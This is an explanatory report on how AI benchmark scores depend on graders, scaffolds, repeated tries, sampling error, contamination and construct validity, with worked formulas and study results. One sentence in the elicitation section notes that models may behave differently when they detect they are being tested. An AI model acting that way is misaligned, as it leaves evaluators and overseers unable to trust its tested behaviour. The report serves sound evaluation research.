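A language model used as a grader handles unexpected phrasing better than a fixed rule, but the wording of its own instructions can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a grader on four models, using five equivalent versions of its instructions. When the grader judged whether answers to reading questions were correct, the models' positions in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between versions. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. With only four models, small changes in score may be enough to swap positions. However, the grader agreed with people about equally well whichever version it used, so a check against human grades might not reveal the problem.

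*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) similarly reports that scores for the same investment-banking presentation could change when the researchers switched graders or just started a new session. They advise keeping the grader fixed and grading more than once before treating a small difference as progress.

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. τ-bench tests how well a model handles simulated customer-service requests, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found significantly higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50.

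### The software around an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, chooses what it sees at each step and decides when to stop. (Many papers call this a harness, a word that others use for test software.)

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software. It scored 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites these results and points out that papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in models.

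*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports a larger effect from a controlled comparison of five models with three scaffolds. It used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, with three attempts at each question. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points. The preregistered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at that level. A scaffold that divides the work among several agents beat a simple one with Claude models but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, so a tester's choice of scaffold could unintentionally favour one developer's models.

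In other studies, the scaffold affects accuracy much less. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's accuracy differed by zero to eight points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the scaffold hardly affected the accuracy of two models, while a third did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the other two. Kimi K3, whose accuracy barely changed, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, the scaffold affected quality modestly and running time substantially.

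Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly models rank under different scaffolds, with higher values meaning more similar rankings. The value was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research, but 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 0.631 to 0.947 and 0.004 to 0.577, respectively. The paper also finds that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its total score much.

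The evidence is mixed on whether the scaffold matters less for better models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the narrower range combines two models and covers fewer scaffolds, and the GAIA results contradict the trend.

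Small tests can exaggerate the effect of test conditions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 τ-bench tasks. The noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

### Computing budget

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on Kreitner and colleagues' sums by almost 22 points, but it does not always help. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares levels of reasoning effort for four models across 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and more effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Those models are now old, and newer ones may use the extra effort better. Still, a reader who does not know the reasoning setting used in a test cannot safely assume that a higher one would have raised the score.

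A limit on output can also lower a score, because a model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit. Raising the limit will not fix every failure. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, failing agents kept working without finding a solution, and the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful run with the same model and scaffold.

Cost matters even when two systems are equally accurate. A company choosing between them would want to know if one uses 40 times as many tokens.

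### One try, several tries and every try

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of succeeding at a task, and one try does not affect the next. The chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries, which researchers call pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that it succeeds every time, usually written pass^k, is

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

A model that succeeds on 20% of tries will succeed at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time, since $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$. A model that succeeds on 90% of tries will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time, since $0.9^8\approx0.43$. So a tester could truthfully report 89% for the first model and 43% for the second, even though the second is much more likely to succeed on any single try.

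Pass@k makes sense when someone can easily recognise a good answer, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. It also suits tests for dangerous abilities, where a single success may be enough to cause harm. Pass^k is more informative about a system that issues refunds without supervision.

These formulas apply to a single task, and putting a benchmark average into them can give badly wrong results. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B solved 12.39% of programming problems on one try. If it had had the same chance on every problem, it would have solved more than 98% of them at least once in 32 tries. It solved 26.32%, and only 30.17% in 128 tries. The model had a good chance on some problems and almost none on many others, where extra tries made little difference.

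The choice between these measures can also change which model looks better. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on changes in land seen in satellite images, reports how often each model was right in three runs of the same 226 questions. Converting its counts into percentages gives these results for four of the models:

| Model | Average of single runs | Right at least once | Right all three times |
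|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 89.8% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 78.2% | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% |

DeepSeek Flash beats GPT-6.1 Terra on single runs, but the gap is small and may be due to chance. Flash leads by a wider margin when one success in three runs is enough, while Terra is more often right all three times.

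*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google's exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each consisting of a question and three close variants. Under its every-time rule, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models could not search the web or run code.

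The best five of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once. Under the every-time rule, these five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 got 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

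*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes whether a model behaves the same way when it sees the same prompt again from whether it does so when irrelevant details change. The every-time rule combines these properties, so a model gets no credit for a family if it always fails one variant or fails just once at random. Astra's results suggest that its mistakes were concentrated in certain families. Faisal gives Astra's single-try score as 97.8%. If its mistakes had been spread evenly at random, it would have earned credit for only about 70% of families ($0.978^{16}\approx0.70$).

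The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the results also do not show that people would do better under the same rule.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) points out that a model that scores 96% to 98% on a single try could fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, for example, it would complete 23 steps without a mistake slightly less than half the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that corrects its mistakes would do better.

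Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in agents directly. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and the sound τ-bench tasks, with five runs per task. For each task, they took the share of runs that succeeded, $s$, and calculated

$$\text{consistency}=(2s-1)^2$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that succeeds on seven runs out of ten scores only 0.16. The researchers averaged these scores over all the tasks and found low consistency in every model, even though they had turned off random sampling wherever they could. A broader reliability score also covers rewording, technical faults and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated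 tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a weak model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. The study covered two benchmarks and used one scaffold for each, so other scaffolds might give different results.

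*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University's response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, argues that nobody should present a single run as evidence of reliable capability. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone who checks its work, but not to work alone.

### The same setup for every model, or the best for each?

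Models respond differently to prompts and scaffolds, so a tester has to decide whether to test them all under the same conditions. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring every model's answers by the same criteria. Whether to also use the same prompts and settings depends on what the tester wants to know.

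A fixed setup is fair when the question is how models perform under those conditions. A firm that plans to use one of two models in its existing software, without adjusting that software, should test both models in it. The result does not show which model would do better if the software were adjusted, and a setup built around one model may put the other at a disadvantage.

Testing how much a model could do, for example to judge whether it could help a criminal, requires strong elicitation. Prompts and settings can differ from model to model, but a comparison is fair only if the tester puts similar effort into each. If a developer spends weeks tuning the setup for its own model and runs a competitor's with default settings, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning.

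Tuning also risks overfitting, meaning the tester finds a setup that happens to suit the test items but works less well on others. The Network's guide therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets. The tester explores the model's behaviour on a handful of items, tunes the setup on most of the rest, and uses the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. The guide also recommends recording the settings that were tried and discarded.

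Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% inside Claude Code, so anyone citing either score has to state which setup the tester used. The 45.9% can be compared with other models' scores on the same scaffold. Comparing the 55.4% with a competitor's score on the standard scaffold would credit the model with an advantage that may come from Claude Code. For claims about the model itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

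Even with good elicitation, a test score may not match behaviour in ordinary use, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Which conditions a claim cannot leave out

Any claim based on repeated attempts should include the number of tries and whether one success was enough or every try had to succeed. Without these details, readers cannot tell what the percentage means. A claim about an agent should also include the scaffold and tools, since changing them can raise or lower the same model's score by ten points or more. For models with adjustable reasoning, it should include the reasoning setting, which can also change the score. Anyone considering using the system will also need the cost per solved task.

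The more precise a claim is, the more the other conditions matter. If a model gets 90% of school mathematics problems right, ordinary changes in wording are unlikely to overturn the claim that it solves most of them, though a faulty rule for extracting its answers could. A different grader, test program or extraction rule could reverse a claim that one model beats another by three points, so a writer making that claim should state that both models were tested with the same ones. If they were not, the three-point difference is not evidence that either model is better.

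## How much of a score could be chance?

Even when two models are tested under identical conditions, one may score three points higher because the questions happened to suit it. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model can answer 83% of all questions of a certain kind, a test of 100 such questions might contain 88 that it can answer, or only 78. Statisticians call this variation sampling error.

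### The interval around a score

The standard error measures the typical size of the variation. For a score that is a share $p$ of $n$ separate questions, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 83 out of 100 questions has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 76% to 90%. If testers repeated this procedure many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true rate.

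ISED gives a slightly different interval for 83 out of 100, from 74% to 89%. Its figures match the Wilson interval, a formula that works better on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the usual interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests.

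ISED's second model scored 87, which has a Wilson interval of 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap widely. However, overlap is only a rough guide, because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is

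$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

This comes to 5.0 points, so the interval for the second model's four-point lead runs from about −6 to 14. The scores show neither that the second model is better nor that the two are equally good.

### Two models, the same questions

If both models answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck in which questions were chosen cancels out. The tester can then compare the models question by question. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to tell them apart.

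Even a question-by-question comparison on 100 questions is not enough to establish a lead of 87 to 83. In the most favourable case, the higher-scoring model correctly answers every question the other does, plus four more. But if two equally good models disagreed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight by chance.

The table shows two invented results on 500 questions. In both, Model A gets 415 right (83%) and Model B gets 435 right (87%).

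| | Models that struggle with the same questions | Models whose mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 395 | 361 |
| Only A right | 20 | 54 |
| Only B right | 40 | 74 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 11 |
| B's lead | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 1.0 to 7.0 points | −0.4 to 8.4 points |

If $a$ is the number of questions that only A gets right and $b$ the number that only B gets right, the standard error of the lead is

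$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

The models in the first column disagree on 60 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Those in the second disagree on 128, which gives 2.3 points, the same as if they had taken separate tests. So the same two scores can be either good evidence that B is better or inconclusive, and a reader cannot tell which from the totals alone.

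Real models tend to resemble the first column. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that those with similar overall scores usually did similarly on individual questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if the tester ignores the pairing. Using the pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

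A researcher can also calculate how many questions a test needs before running it. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

Ranking models involves many comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. The real figure would differ because comparisons that share a model are not independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends that rankings account for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) checked 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard,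 a public ranking, was better than the one just below it, and found statistical support for only three. Neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to be close, so this doesn't mean that the top and bottom models are equally good.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate draw. But a reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 points when he used a clustered standard error, which accounts for similar results within a passage. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

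When all groups are the same size, a simple formula shows roughly how much wider the interval should be:

$$\text{widening factor}=\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in each group. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if a model always gets the whole group right or the whole group wrong.

Qiu tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) using GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals that contained the right value fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation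 between variants of the same template was about 0.74, which means the intervals should be 2.8 times as wide. Intervals widened by this factor contained the right value nearly as often as they should.

Grouping matters less when the questions in a group have little in common. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to 12 software projects, drawing 40 tasks from only two projects increased the standard deviation by about a quarter.

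### Running the test again

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two randomness settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even with random sampling turned off, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with one scaffold, because the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences. A two-point improvement measured with a single run could therefore easily be noise. Scores vary more on tests with fewer problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition, where one extra correct answer adds more than three points, varied by up to 15 points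 between runs.

Testers can reduce this variation by collecting $K$ answers to each question and averaging them:

$$\text{variance of the score}=\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{questions}}$ reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Collecting four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but collecting more can never remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, a tester should not count five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 separate results.

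Some published intervals reflect only the variation between runs. This is true of the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks for agents. On that leaderboard, the intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the intervals to include variation between tasks and between scaffolds, and found that they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

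### The questions on the test, or all questions like them?

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy in its guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the given questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

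The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from variation in the model's answers. This measure suits a fixed list, such as a driving test with published questions. Most capability claims are about generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of the same kind. Its intervals are wider because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

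Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard statistical method that few AI evaluators use. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-d_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that language model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%, and if ability is two units higher, it is 88%. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, which allows it to estimate performance on questions outside the test.

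They applied it to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult tasks from BIG-Bench) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, often with narrower intervals. It also showed details that are lost in an average. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the models on GPQA-Diamond, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a group of models averaged about 83%, but they answered individual questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task.

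The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. Researchers can check some of these against the data, but usually not whether the questions represent the wider class, because benchmark makers rarely draw questions at random from a defined population.

### When a model never succeeds

Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks in a test. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

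$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zero successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%. A 3% rate may be negligible for a bookkeeper, but at that rate someone who made a million attempts at a harmful task would succeed about 30,000 times. The rule also applies to failures, so a model that succeeds in all 100 trials may still fail up to about 3% of the time.

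The rule covers only trials of the same kind under the same setup, so a zero alone cannot establish inability.

### Publishing the best of many results

An interval around a single score assumes that the tester would have published the score whatever it was. Suppose instead that a developer builds several versions of a model, all with a true rate of 83%, gives each its own 100 questions and publishes only the highest score. The expected result is approximately

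$$\text{best score}\approx p+c_K\times\text{SE}$$

where $c_K$ depends on the number of versions, $K$. It is 1.16 for five versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 3.8 points, the best of five would score about 87%, the best of ten about 89% and the best of 27 just over 90%. So the 87 in ISED's example is what one would expect from the best of five models that are no better than the one that scored 83.

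Similar versions tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related versions may need only as much correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are.

The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. More votes reduce the effect of luck. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 would add about 45 points if each version had around 160 votes, but about 10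 points with 3,464, the typical number for a newly listed model.

Choosing which benchmarks to report has a similar effect. If a developer's model and an equally good rival take 20 unrelated benchmarks, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant lead for the developer's model ($1-0.975^{20}\approx0.40$). The developer can avoid the problem by publishing all the results, or by testing the chosen version again on new questions and publishing that score.

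### Precise answers from a poor test

Some researchers worry that confidence intervals make scores look more certain than they are, since the intervals usually cover only sampling error. Messing demonstrates this with Chatbot Arena data, using language models as graders instead of human voters. He defined the right value as the average over three graders and five prompts. With one grader and one prompt, the ordinary 95% intervals were reasonably accurate for 100 comparisons between models, but with 2,000 comparisons they contained the right value only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the interval around one grader's biased estimate. Using several graders and prompts, and including the variation between them in the interval, fixed this.

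But no formula can make up for questions that are missing from a test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark whose results are precise but incomplete because it leaves out coded hate speech. A narrow interval does not rule out contamination either.

For this reason, it helps to state what an interval covers. The interval is still worth reporting, because sampling error alone is often enough to refute a claim that one model is better than another.

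## What does a score permit a researcher to say a model can, or cannot, do?

A model could do well on a test of 10,000 sums and still be useless to a bookkeeper whose spreadsheets are full of negative numbers. To infer an ability from a score, or performance at work from an ability, a researcher needs further assumptions and evidence for each.

### From a score to an ability to real use

Freiesleben and Zezulka write this reasoning as

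$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where a measurement $M$, together with assumptions $A$, supports an inference $I$. They break the inference into steps, each with its own assumptions. The table applies their steps to Model A, the invented model that adds large numbers, and includes an extra row for real use.

| Claim | What the claim assumes |
|---|---|
| Model A got 96% of 500 sums right | The tester kept honest records |
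| It would get about 96% of similar sums right | The model had not learned from the test sums, and they are a large enough random sample |
| It would do about as well on other addition tests | The score holds up under other wordings, number lengths and metrics |
| It can add | The tests cover what people mean by addition, and the metric rewards it |
| It will add correctly in a firm's accounts | The firm's sums and working conditions resemble those in the tests |
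| The firm should use it | The benefits outweigh the cost of mistakes, and nobody suffers unfairly |

Each claim also requires the assumptions in the rows above it. The claim that Model A can add depends on construct validity, and the claim about the firm's accounts depends on external validity. The score doesn't support a claim if any of the claim's assumptions is false, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to look for the weakest one. For Model A, the weakest is probably the assumption that the test sums resemble the firm's.

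A researcher who cannot defend an assumption can often still make a narrower claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original method. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores were therefore good evidence of which models classified images better, but not of how often a model would be right. Rankings of language models are less reliable, because a different grader or scaffold can change the order.

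### What makes a test a test of reasoning

Nobody can observe reasoning directly, in people or in models. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what makes a test of such an ability valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares their main answers and considers which suits language models.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom gives the strictest answer, that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is hard to show for a language model. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing that corresponds to an ability as broad as reasoning.

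In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's argument-based account, validity applies to the claim a test is used to support, not to the test itself, so no benchmark is valid in general. A high score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, may be good evidence that a model solves such problems but poor evidence that it reasons logically. Researchers who follow this account state the claim they want to make, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the claim to fit the evidence. Freiesleben objects that this procedure gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

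Freiesleben draws on a 1955 proposal by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined an ability by its place in a network of related abilities and tasks (a "nomological network"). In one widely used theory of human mental abilities, reasoning includes continuing sequences, drawing conclusions from premises and planning, and people who reason well tend to have a good working memory. Predictions based on such a network can turn out wrong. If a model continues number sequences perfectly but fails at simple logic, its score on sequences is a poor measure of reasoning in this sense.

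One objection is that the network describes people, and abilities may fit together differently in language models. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human version, because readers will interpret "reasoning" as they would if it described a person. This seems sensible, and it means that a researcher who uses the word for something narrower has to say so.

Two "reasoning" tests whose scores correlate may have little in common except that large models do well on both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyses results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where model size strongly predicts performance. Scores on different tests rise together as models grow, so the method psychologists use to find a shared ability mostly detects size. The thesis proposes a statistical model that separates size from ability, and its estimates of ability predicted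 scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method did.

### What 445 benchmark papers did

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark makers deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those 522, excluded some, and answered a fixed list of questions about the remaining 445.

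| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

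Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned a concept that experts define in different ways, such as harmlessness. The way items were chosen also limits which claims a score can support. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

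The review ends with eight recommendations. Makers of benchmarks should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and discuss the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure of the ability.

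Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K. Its problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model may fail one because it multiplied wrongly. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7, which the scoring software would calculate. Models also did noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind written by other researchers, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and object only when people interpret the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

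The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and these appear in many product announcements.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can stop supporting the claims people base on it. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a description of a real software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model writes a fix and gets credit only if the code passes every one of a set of tests the model has not seen. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 older problems and removed the faulty ones. Developers then reported scores on it with most major model releases.

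In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

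The auditors found faults in 82 tasks, which were 59.4% of the tasks they examined and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The higher figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because they examined only tasks that were difficult for o3. If no model could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faults in the benchmark may have caused most of the remaining failures.

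But some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number.

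This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how many points each gained as a result, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The flawed tests also reward memory, because a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" passes where a better programmer that has never seen the task fails. Researchers therefore can't assume that the points lost to flawed tests offset the points gained from contamination.

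The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page about its own runs of the benchmark. It uses only 484 of the 500 tasks, so its scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the full set. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it found some milder contamination there too. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose keeping questions secret until the test and replacing some of them in every round. Secrecy makes leaks less likely, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. Wohnig and colleagues also propose having reviewers check the questions and publish them after use.

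### A 12-hour time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results in a unit that seems easy to understand. It measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

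$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time is

$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A claim that quotes a horizon without the success rate could therefore be off by a factor of ten.

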